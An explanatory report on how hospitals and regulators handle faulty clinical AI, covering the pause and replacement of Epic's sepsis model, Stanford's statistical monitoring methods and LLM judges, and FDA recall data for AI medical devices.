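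The hospitals had cancelled planned operations to make room for COVID-19 patients. This left fewer relatively healthy patients in the hospitals, which would explain why the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. But the total number of alerts also rose, and sending patients home cannot cause that, so the additional alerts must have come from the patients who were now in the hospitals.

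Researchers disagree about whether those alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call them spurious and attribute them to dataset shift, arguing that the pandemic changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues are more cautious because they counted alerts without checking how many were correct, and because the remaining patients were sicker on average. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19.

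These findings are compatible because, if COVID-19 raised most patients' scores, the ranking could stay the same while many more people crossed a fixed threshold. The hospital might then have reduced the alerts by raising the threshold. But it needed results from the new patients to choose a sensible one, and in April 2020 it had only a few weeks of those results. It could pause the alerts without them. Pausing also made sense even if the alerts were correct because, as Wong, Cao and colleagues point out, hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis, and it may not have suited patients with COVID-19.

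The hospital seems to have hidden the alerts but kept the model running, since Kamran and colleagues had scores for hospitalisations throughout 2020. This amounts to shadow mode, in which a system runs without showing its outputs to decision-makers. It lets a hospital keep measuring a model without exposing patients and staff to its errors.

None of these studies compares sepsis patients' outcomes during the pause with those before it, so the pause's effect on patients is unknown. While the alert was off, doctors and nurses had to recognise sepsis themselves. The pause probably did little harm at Michigan, because the model had been adding little before treatment began, but it could have done more at a hospital where the model worked better.

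### How the alerts came back

The pause was temporary, although Finlayson and colleagues wrote in July 2021 that the committee had decided to "decommission" the model. The alerts may have returned by November 2021, when Piatek's article on the 24-hospital study quoted Singh as saying that the hospital "use[s]" an alert threshold of 6. They had certainly returned before Michigan changed to the new version in November 2024, because Wong, Currey and colleagues report that all the hospitals in their study used the old version for live alerts until they switched.

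The studies do not cover when or why the hospital restarted the alert, or whether it first checked the model on its new mix of patients. Restarting the alert needed at least as much evidence as pausing it, because by mid-2021 the hospital's own researchers had shown that the model performed poorly even before the pandemic.

### What Epic changed

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan validation appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to a company statement in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review). Dutta and colleagues date the release to November 2022.

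The new version is a different kind of model, made up of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. The effect of one reading can therefore depend on another, so a high pulse, for instance, can count for more when blood pressure is low. Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it, according to internal documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

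For its labels, Epic adopted an international definition called Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. But Sepsis-3 came out in 2016, two years before the first model's release, so Epic could at least have tested the model against the definition before hospitals began using the model.

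The change reduced the problem with the labels but did not remove it. Researchers cannot directly observe whether a doctor suspects an infection, so they infer it from the record, usually from an order for a culture together with antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that patients whose sepsis nobody treated therefore do not count as cases. If the new model also misses such a patient, the evaluation counts the miss as a correct result.

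### Testing the new version against the old

Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems after each had switched to the new version. The old version kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, on every measure and at every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

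The new version largely fixed the main design fault. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Depending on the site, the first alert for the cases it caught typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

Results for the new version differed a good deal from one health system to the next.

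| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that score | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

At Michigan, a threshold of 14 already missed 40% of sepsis cases, so if the hospital had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer cases than it expected. The model did better in health systems where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse in the two large specialist centres, whose patients were sicker and stayed longer.

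The last column of the table points to a systematic error in the new version. The model gives unreliable scores during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, so Epic advised ignoring those scores. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught only about 42% of the total. A hospital could shrink this group by testing blood sooner, which would improve the alert without changing the model.

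The test may have favoured the new version, which was sending live alerts while the old version ran silently. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient became more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert more likely to count as correct. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the new version in shadow mode. They trained it on about 250,000 past encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US, and then recorded its scores for 198,494 new ones. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other common definitions. It did not fall when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures, but it dropped to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before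 the first lactate test. At a threshold that flagged about a fifth of all encounters, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, but only 11% of flagged encounters were true cases.

False alerts remain common, and the usual way of counting understates them. Most studies count each patient once, using the highest score the patient received, but nurses have to decide whether to act on every alert. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of counting on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. Counted by patient, the new version had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked whether each score correctly predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Tufts had not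 trained the model on its own patients, which probably made the results worse. In the four-system study, where every site had done so, the AUROC for individual scores was between 0.75 and 0.86 over the next four hours.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for some hours after the first, as Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to guessing. Patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alert earlier in their stay, and the mute can then hide a later, correct one. Muting makes the alerts bearable for staff but can lead to new missed cases, so a hospital should test the mute setting as carefully as the model.

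### Hospitals that kept the old version

In May 2025 Epic reported that 125 organisations were using the old version and 78 the new one, according to Dutta and colleagues. By August the new version had reached 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, Wong, Currey and colleagues write, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. At least half of the organisations using the model therefore lacked the repair three years after Epic released it. Some have probably switched since August.

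A repair to a shared model helps only the customers that install it, and installing the Epic model takes more work than an ordinary software update. Mass General Brigham had to match the model's inputs to its own records, train it and run it silently for more than five months before it considered using the alerts. These checks are sensible because results vary so much between hospitals. But if a hospital leaves the old version running in the meantime, its patients are still exposed to errors that the maker has already reduced.

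Few of the hospitals seem to have considered switching the alerts off while they prepared. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but they say this was not feasible because the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care. However, one of the four, Michigan, had managed without the alerts in 2020.

The large number of organisations on the old version also affects how to interpret the most recent review of Epic's models. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model and found an average AUROC of 0.65, below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. Results for individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The evidence is narrower than its total of 922,754 patients suggests, because nine of the 11 results came from one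 hospital network and the other two came from the Michigan studies, which cover overlapping periods.

The nine-hospital study helps explain the spread. The old version did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a summary by IHPI, a health policy institute at Michigan. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other conditions in very sick patients.

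According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that the review mostly covered its first-generation models and that hospitals can now adapt its sepsis model to their own patients. Epic also cited the four-system study as independent confirmation. This is a fair defence of the new version but no reassurance about the old one, and the four-system study is evidence that organisations still using the old version should switch.

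### Whether patients did better

There is little evidence on whether the alert improves patient outcomes, and most of it concerns the old version. Outcomes have to be measured separately from accuracy, because staff may ignore an accurate model or act as they would have without it, and an inaccurate one can still do some good if it prompts them to look again at the right patients.

The most favourable result came from a randomised trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland. Patients whose doctors could see the model's warnings received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who had usual care. The warnings also went to pharmacists, who could help get the drugs to the patient. The trial is good evidence that even the old version could help in one emergency department with a well-organised response. It does not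 show that the alerts helped on ordinary wards, where patients stay for days and a fever or a fast pulse has more varied causes.

At another hospital, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. Dutta and colleagues, who describe this study, warn that it had a high risk of bias. It compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alert leads staff to diagnose more of the mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients will fall even if no more patients survive. A third study, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found that sepsis patients did not receive antibiotics any sooner.

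Neither the four-system study nor the Mass General Brigham study tested whether using the new version reduced deaths or improved any other outcome. Its better accuracy makes a benefit more likely, but hospitals that switch are relying on that inference.

### How long each response took

The hospital paused the alerts less than a month after the first COVID-19 admission, which relieved the nurses at once. But when the alerts resumed, they came from the same version of the model, with the same design faults.

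The replacement corrected much of the underlying error, but it arrived about four years after the first release, and hospitals then took more time to adopt it. Oregon Health & Science University switched in August 2023, MetroHealth that October and Emory in August 2024. Michigan followed in November 2024, more than three years after its researchers published their validation. The first large test of the new version across several health systems came out in February 2026.

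Much of the difference in speed came from how visible each fault was. Nurses could see that there were too many alerts, but missing alerts were invisible on the ward, and it took a study of tens of thousands of records to show how many there were. That finding does not appear to have led to a second pause. Michigan was still using the old version for live alerts in 2024, after Kamran and colleagues had shown that it was no better than chance before treatment began.

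## How a hospital monitors its AI: Stanford Health Care and the statistics of detection

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, routinely checks its AI systems for faults that clinicians may not notice on the ward, such as the missed sepsis cases at Michigan. Its staff write monitoring plans for these systems and decide in advance how they will respond to poor results. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind these plans.

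Under any monitoring plan, a hospital needs a minimum number of confirmed cases before it can tell a real fall in accuracy from chance. Collecting that many can take years if the condition is rare or the group of patients is small.

### Three kinds of measure, each with an owner

Keyes and colleagues divide monitoring into three parts. System integrity covers whether the software runs and receives the right data, including after changes to the hospital's other computer systems. Performance covers whether its outputs stay accurate as patients and medical practice change. Impact covers whether clinicians and patients still benefit. A model can do well on the first two and fail on the third if it picks out the right patients but nobody acts on its advice.

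For each measure, the plan specifies when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do. Knight Capital had no such plan for its warning emails. At Stanford, engineers are responsible for system integrity, data scientists and informaticists for performance, and business analysts and the system's owners in the organisation for impact. These details come from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the framework paper, which counts 12 systems with such plans.

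The most detailed figures concern ChatEHR, which Stanford built to let language models read patients' records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes seven "automations", each of which applies fixed instructions to fixed types of data. Clinicians can also ask their own questions in a chat window.

To monitor the integrity of the automations, staff log errors and delays. From time to time they also re-extract some test patients' records and compare them with the saved copies. If a laboratory has changed its units or a department has redesigned a form, the two copies will differ. To monitor performance, the team reruns each automation on a set of past cases labelled by clinicians whenever a provider updates or withdraws the underlying language model. This helps them catch cases that the old version got right and the new one gets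 wrong.

The team measures impact by tracking what happens to the patients a tool flags. Clinicians' feedback on a tool that identifies possible hospice candidates was 81% positive, but they referred to inpatient hospice only 20% of the patients they had confirmed as suitable. The 20% figure is hard to interpret alone because a suitable patient may not want hospice care. One automation, which finds patients who could move to a less intensive site, has no performance figure because Stanford introduced it before collecting feedback consistently.

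### What the hospital did with the results

Stanford first used the hospice tool in a pilot. OwnYourAI reports that a review of all three kinds of measure then led the hospital to expand its use. According to Censinet's *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, clinicians can answer a recommendation with "Not relevant", and the hospital adjusts or retires the tool if the share of such answers passes a set threshold.

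A second review concerned a model for identifying peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. Primary care doctors often overlook the disease, and the tool is meant to show them high-risk patients along with a quick way to order an evaluation, according to Stanford Medicine's *Stanford Develops AI Tool to Identify Peripheral Artery Disease*. The review found that some measures of how staff used the tool fell short of their thresholds, a problem the hospital would have missed if it had measured only the model's accuracy. The hospital changed the workflow, and more of the patients were then evaluated for the disease.

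Neither review led to a pause. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, has described the aim as identifying unsuccessful uses quickly and "killing them", according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026).

A third tool shows how much work it takes to interpret a bad result. When surgical patients have other serious illnesses, hospital physicians sometimes share their care with the surgeons. The tool reads the records of the next day's patients and recommends which of them need this shared care. Wang, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage*, report that the chosen language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, agreed with expert labels on 96% of past cases. The team had used the same cases to develop the tool, which may have inflated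 that figure.

The tool went live in September 2025 and had assessed 6,193 patients by February 2026. It flagged 94% of the patients the physicians judged suitable (its sensitivity). But its specificity, the share of unsuitable patients it leaves unflagged, had fallen from at least 95% to 74%. The physicians judged only 58% of the patients it flagged to be suitable.

Wang and colleagues read the physicians' comments on the 203 apparent false alarms. In 30 cases the patient needed a level of care, often intensive care, that the physicians' service did not cover, and in 22 the patient was under a surgical team that the service did not work with. The tool's written criteria mentioned neither exclusion. In another 76 cases the physician thought the patient's illnesses were not complex enough. The researchers checked the records of 30 of these patients and found that 12 clearly met the criteria,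 so the physicians were probably wrong about those 12. The researchers blamed the language model for two of 19 cases in which the tool had apparently missed a patient. Better criteria would therefore have prevented many more of the errors than a newer model.

The physicians' feedback is also a weak standard. They recorded a decision for only 17% of patients, who may not have been typical, and they could see the tool's recommendation at the time. Before the tool existed, physicians had identified 55% of the eligible patients in the test cases. If the tool is more accurate than the physicians, comparing it with their decisions will understate its accuracy.

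Even the choice of summary figure matters. Shah and colleagues report 77.9% positive feedback for the same tool. That figure is well above the 58% for flagged patients but close to the 79% agreement across all reviewed patients, so it may include the many cases in which the tool and the physician agreed that nothing was needed.

### Comparing new data with old data

The quickest statistical check needs no diagnoses. The hospital compares each new batch of patients with a reference set of earlier ones and investigates if the difference is larger than chance would explain. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists about a dozen suitable tests. One of them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose that 30% of last year's patients were under 50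 but 45% of this month's are, and that the gap is no wider at any other age cutoff. With 10,000 earlier patients and 500 new ones, chance alone would produce a gap larger than about 6 percentage points only about one time in 20, so a 15-point gap signals a shift.

Guan and colleagues describe how the same method works on a model's outputs. If the model normally gives 15% of patients a high score and the figure jumps to 25%, something has changed, although it may be the patients rather than the model. Other tests compare many measurements at once, but they need more data to detect a change of the same size.

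Statistical significance is a poor guide to importance here. With 50,000 patients in each group, the test would flag a gap of less than one point, which might have no effect on the model. It is more dangerous for the test to miss a harmful change, which can happen when a new diagnostic guideline makes the model less accurate without changing the incoming data.

This kind of check also cannot find a fault that was there from the start. The health-needs algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients every year, so comparing one year's data with the next might have shown nothing unusual.

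### How many confirmed cases a hospital needs

To learn whether accuracy has fallen, the hospital has to compare the AI's outputs with confirmed diagnoses. Dolin and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large a fall would matter clinically, and then testing whether accuracy has fallen by more than that. This avoids alarms about trivial changes, but it requires someone to choose the threshold.

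Suppose a model that detects bleeding in the brain had a sensitivity of 90% when the hospital installed it, and the hospital wants to know if sensitivity has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The standard approximation for the number of confirmed bleeds is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

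The figure 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.842 to the 80% chance of detection. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance at each level of sensitivity. Among 69 bleeds, the hospital would expect about 7 misses if nothing had changed and about 14 if sensitivity had fallen. It would raise the alarm at 12 misses.

If 2% of scans show a bleed, the hospital needs 3,450 scans to collect 69 cases. At 50 scans a day, that takes 69 days. Collecting 69 cases from a group that makes up 10% of its patients takes 690 days, or nearly two years, if bleeds are equally common in that group.

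The calculation also shows how long an average can hide a failure in one group. If sensitivity falls to 50% in that group and stays at 90% for everyone else, the overall figure falls only to 86%, a change so small that it takes more than a year to detect. A hospital that monitors the group separately needs only eight cases from it to detect the problem, because the drop within the group is so large.

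| Fall in sensitivity | Patients tested | Confirmed bleeds needed | Time at 50 scans a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | All | 69 | 69 days |
| 90% to 80% | Group making up 10% | 69 | 690 days |
| 90% to 86% | All | 386 | 386 days |
| 90% to 50% | Group making up 10% | 8 | 80 days |

Splitting the results is therefore worthwhile even when the groups are small, because it can reveal severe faults early. But each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the share of alarms that are false when many tests are run.

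### Looking repeatedly without more false alarms

Repeated testing over time causes the same problem. A hospital that tests a fresh batch of cases every week, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model never changes. Staff who have investigated several of these may ignore the next alarm. Testing once a year avoids the problem but could leave a fault in place for months.

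Sequential tests let the hospital check the results after every case. In the brain-bleed example, the hospital could start with a score of 1. Each time it confirms a bleed, it doubles the score if the model missed the bleed and multiplies it by 8/9 if the model caught it. It uses these multipliers because a miss is twice as likely at 80% sensitivity as at 90%, and a catch is 8/9 as likely. The hospital raises the alarm if the score reaches 20.

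If sensitivity is still 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often anyone checks it. If sensitivity was already 80% when the test began, the alarm comes after about 75 confirmed bleeds on average, although it can take much longer by chance.

The simple version reacts slowly to a fault that begins after a long period of good results, because those results push the score close to zero. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart solves this by never letting the score fall below its starting point. But it will eventually give a false alarm, so the hospital has to choose a threshold that makes false alarms tolerably rare. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, cites earlier work that used CUSUM charts to monitor medical AI.

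A gradual decline in accuracy is harder to detect than a sudden drop, because the early cases show little sign of it. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland in which models that predicted deaths in hospital stayed effective for more than a year and then slowly became less accurate.

### Agreement among several models

A hospital can also look for doubtful outputs one at a time. Researchers at Stanford's radiology department built a monitor that compares a main model for detecting brain bleeds with five others that do the same task but have different designs. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study, which used nearly 3,000 scans. The monitor reports how many of the five models agree with the main one. If all agree, the radiologist can have more confidence in the result, and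 if few do, the radiologist can look again or ask a colleague. The monitor needs only the main model's outputs, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product whose inner workings are secret.

When the main model reported a bleed, the warnings improved accuracy more than enough to justify the false alarms, whether bleeds were common or rare. When it reported no bleed, the warnings helped a little if bleeds were common, but the false alarms often outweighed the benefit if bleeds were rare.

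A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the main model catches 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of the other scans. The monitor flags 80% of the main model's wrong "no bleed" results and 10% of its correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 scans show bleeds, the monitor will give about 24 correct warnings and 67 false ones, so about one warning in four is correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 scans show bleeds, it will give fewer than two correct warnings and about 93 false ones, so only one warning in nearly 60 is correct.

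The monitor worked best with four or five additional models, and training them on more than about a quarter of the available data helped little. Its own errors mostly involved very faint bleeds and features that closely resemble bleeding, which radiologists also find difficult. This is a problem of correlated errors, because if six models all overlook the same faint bleed, their agreement is falsely reassuring. The monitor also performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups, so it could be least reliable for the groups where a hospital most needs a check. Each new use requires labelled scans for training, which smaller hospitals may not have.

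A hospital could treat a falling rate of agreement as a sign of a general decline in the AI's performance, without waiting for diagnoses. Fang and colleagues also recommend the monitor for this purpose, but their results concern individual scans and do not show how quickly it would detect a decline.

### When the confirmed diagnosis is late or misleading

The 69-day calculation assumed that the hospital immediately learns the truth about every scan. This is nearly right for brain bleeds if a radiologist reads each scan anyway, but not for missed cancers. A hospital that follows up only flagged patients can measure the model's positive predictive value but cannot measure its sensitivity, because the cases the model missed are among the patients it did not flag.

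Software can reduce the work of collecting diagnoses. Aidoc's *Using a Large Language Model for Postdeployment Monitoring of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence* describes using a language model, with human oversight, to track a commercial detector of blood clots in the lung over 15 months and 11,999 scans, far more than most hospitals could review by hand. However, any errors the language model makes affect the hospital's estimate of the detector's accuracy.

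A correct alert can also look false afterward if doctors act on it and prevent the deterioration. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the deteriorations, the hospital will record 20 correct alerts and 80 false ones. The model's positive predictive value will appear to fall from 40% to 20%, although the model has not changed and patients are better off. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it may learn to give low scores to patients who need treatment.

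With images, the greater risk is that the model influences the person who supplies the diagnosis. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of mammograms in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. If a radiologist accepts the model's wrong answer and the hospital then checks the model against the radiologist's report, it will count the mistake as a correct result.

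One remedy is to have other experts review a random sample of cases without seeing the model's output. Another is to run the model in shadow mode, so that it cannot affect treatment or diagnosis. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes software that Stanford used to run twelve models silently inside its record system. But a model in shadow mode doesn't help anyone, so the method suits a trial period better than permanent monitoring.

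### Language models as judges of clinical text

A patient's record has no single correct summary, so Stanford checks the summaries from ChatEHR's chat window by breaking them into individual claims and comparing each claim with the record. Shah and colleagues applied this method to 719 summaries from September to December 2025 and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries contained at most one unsupported claim. In an earlier pilot, the average was 2.49, and common errors involved the order of events, laboratory values and who had done what.

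User feedback would not have provided these figures. Only about 5% of users rated any answers, and two-thirds of the ratings were positive. A clinician who asks for a summary to avoid reading a long record may also have no easy way to notice an error.

Checking the facts in a summary cannot reveal what the summary leaves out. Hospitals and suppliers increasingly use a second language model as a judge, instructed to assess whether a text is accurate, complete and safe. Such judges are much cheaper than clinicians, which makes them attractive when there are many texts to check. One supplier's software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues. But across eight designs, judges were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. They did better when they checked each fact in the transcript of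 the visit against the note.

A judge can agree closely with clinicians and still have this weakness. If five of 100 notes are unsafe and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with the clinicians on 95% of them and finds none of the unsafe ones. In an evaluation of a system for treating children, judges instructed to give a pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Combined verdicts from several models agreed with the physicians no more closely than the best single judge did.

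Judges also change over time. In one audit of software that writes clinical notes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The judge's verdicts can also change when a provider updates the underlying model, even if the product's name stays the same. If scores then fall, the hospital cannot immediately tell whether the notes got worse or the judge got stricter.

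Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest having the judge re-score a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already assessed. Because these notes have not changed, any change in their scores must come from the judge. If the scores for the fixed set hold steady while those for new notes fall, the cause is more likely to be the system that writes the notes or a change in the patients. Clinicians should also read a random sample of the notes that the judge passed, because the judge will not refer errors it misses.

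Using the judge's scores to choose between versions of a system is also risky. A judge that doesn't penalise missing safety instructions may give a higher score to a version that leaves them out, and the scores will then rise as the notes get worse. Human judgement is an imperfect standard too. Three urologists who reviewed an AI auditor's warnings about 124 consultations often disagreed about which warnings mattered.

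### The case for rigorous testing, and its cost

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should use tests with known error rates as standard practice. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. Hospitals' own checks tend to be occasional and manual, so patients may already have been harmed by the time a clinician notices a decline in performance. The proposed tests cover models that make predictions but not systems that generate text, for which the methods are less developed.

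Ordinary safety reporting is a poor substitute for monitoring because it often depends on clinicians, patients or relatives noticing that something has gone wrong. A patient whom a model has wrongly scored as healthy, for example, may never know that they were scored. Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) warns that existing systems do not easily detect the risks from AI.

The practical objection is that many hospitals cannot do what Stanford does. Keyes and colleagues list two difficulties: the effort and cost for health systems with limited resources, and disagreements inside large organisations about what counts as success. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that most institutions monitored their models by ad hoc methods. One informatician recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring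 anything", and that the first improvement was to check each model at least once a year.

IHI, a US institute for improving health care, proposes that hospitals, at a minimum, review each tool on a fixed schedule, specify which measures to report and set thresholds that trigger a formal decision about whether to keep using it. This is a sensible starting point and does not require automated dashboards. Adding the sequential test described above would cost little, since a spreadsheet can do the arithmetic, but the main expense is obtaining reliable diagnoses.

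A hospital that does 10 brain scans a day, with the same 2% rate of bleeds, would need 345 days to detect the fall from 90% to 80%, even with unlimited staff, so it needs evidence from elsewhere. Fang and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring suppliers to make monitoring possible as a condition of use, perhaps with oversight from an independent body such as the American College of Radiology.

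Suppliers could pool results from many customers. Twenty hospitals each doing 50 scans a day would together collect 69 bleeds in under four days. The pooled results would reveal a fault that affects all of them, such as a bad update. But if sensitivity fell to 80% at only one of the 20, pooled sensitivity would fall from 90% to 89.5%, and the supplier would notice the problem only by examining each hospital's results separately.

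## Recalls and incident reports for AI medical devices in the United States

A hospital that finds a fault in a commercial AI system sees the effect only on its own patients, but hundreds of other hospitals may use the same version. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act for all of them. It authorises medical devices for sale, collects reports of harm and oversees recalls. By December 2026 it had authorised more than 1,600 devices with AI functions, according to the Taiwanese news report *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026).

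Under US law, a recall of a medical device, including AI software, can mean either pausing its use or correcting it while it stays in place. The main studies of AI software recalls do not show how many were of each kind.

### How a fault reaches the FDA

Nearly all AI devices come to market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker does not have to test the device prospectively on patients, so some faults are found only after hospitals start using it.

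From then on, the maker must tell the FDA about any death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The normal deadline is 30 days, or five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions.

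The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, note that the FDA first developed this system for hardware such as stents and hip implants. It works well enough for some AI faults. For example, two of the reports describe a remote monitoring platform that failed to send emergency alerts to the intended staff. Nobody was seriously harmed, but there was an obvious danger that the failure would happen again.

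A device can stay in use after someone reports a problem with it. The maker investigates and usually decides for itself whether to start a recall. The FDA can order one if the maker fails to act, but rarely does, according to Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. The FDA then puts the recall in one of three classes. Class I means there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. In Class II, any harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or serious harm is only a remote possibility. In Class III, the device is unlikely to harm anyone. By one count, 145 of the more than 1,100 US device recalls of all kinds in 2025 were Class I.

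### Removing a device or correcting it in place

The FDA's rules define a recall as a firm's "removal or correction" of a product that breaks the law, so the term can cover several responses to the same error. Suppose a program that measures tumours gives lengths 10% too short on images from one make of scanner. The program's maker could tell hospitals to stop using it until a new version is ready, to stop using it with that make of scanner only, or to check those measurements by hand until an update arrives a month later. The FDA could record any of these as a recall.

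Chen and colleagues examined 162 recalls among 878 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by March 2024. The recorded cause of 75 (46%) was the design of the software or a change to it. Software accounted for only 9% of recalls among 510(k) devices in general. Makers were still investigating another 37 of the AI recalls, so the final share could be as high as 69%. Recall totals do not show how often hospitals kept using an AI device while its maker corrected the software, and the share of recalls attributed to software is the nearest figure.

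These figures describe the causes of the recalls but not the remedies. Most of the 75 recalls probably ended with a software update, but Chen and colleagues did not record whether hospitals used the devices in the meantime.

The totals also leave out some patches. If a device already meets its specification and the maker improves it, the FDA treats the change as an enhancement, not a recall. Retraining a model to make it more accurate may therefore never appear in the recall figures, even if the old version was failing one group of patients. Searching the recorded causes for systematic errors would not help much either, because the FDA's 42 categories of cause include packaging and expiry dates but not unsuitable training data or a change in the patient population.

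### How often makers recall AI devices

The most widely reported study is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). In November 2024 the researchers matched all 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to its recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). They counted a recall that covered several devices once for each device.

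Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of the 182 recall events, and delays or loss of function led to another 44. The FDA had not closed 108 of the 182, including 20 that were more than three years old. An open recall can mean that some customers have not installed the correction, though it does not prove that faulty devices are still in use. Customers' delays in installing the new version also slowed the replacement of Epic's sepsis model.

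Of the 182 events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues put at about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because many AI devices were new in 2024 and had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. According to the study's survival estimates, which allow for this, 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. The risk was therefore about twice as high in the first year as in each of the next two, so devices that have recalls do seem to have them early in many cases.

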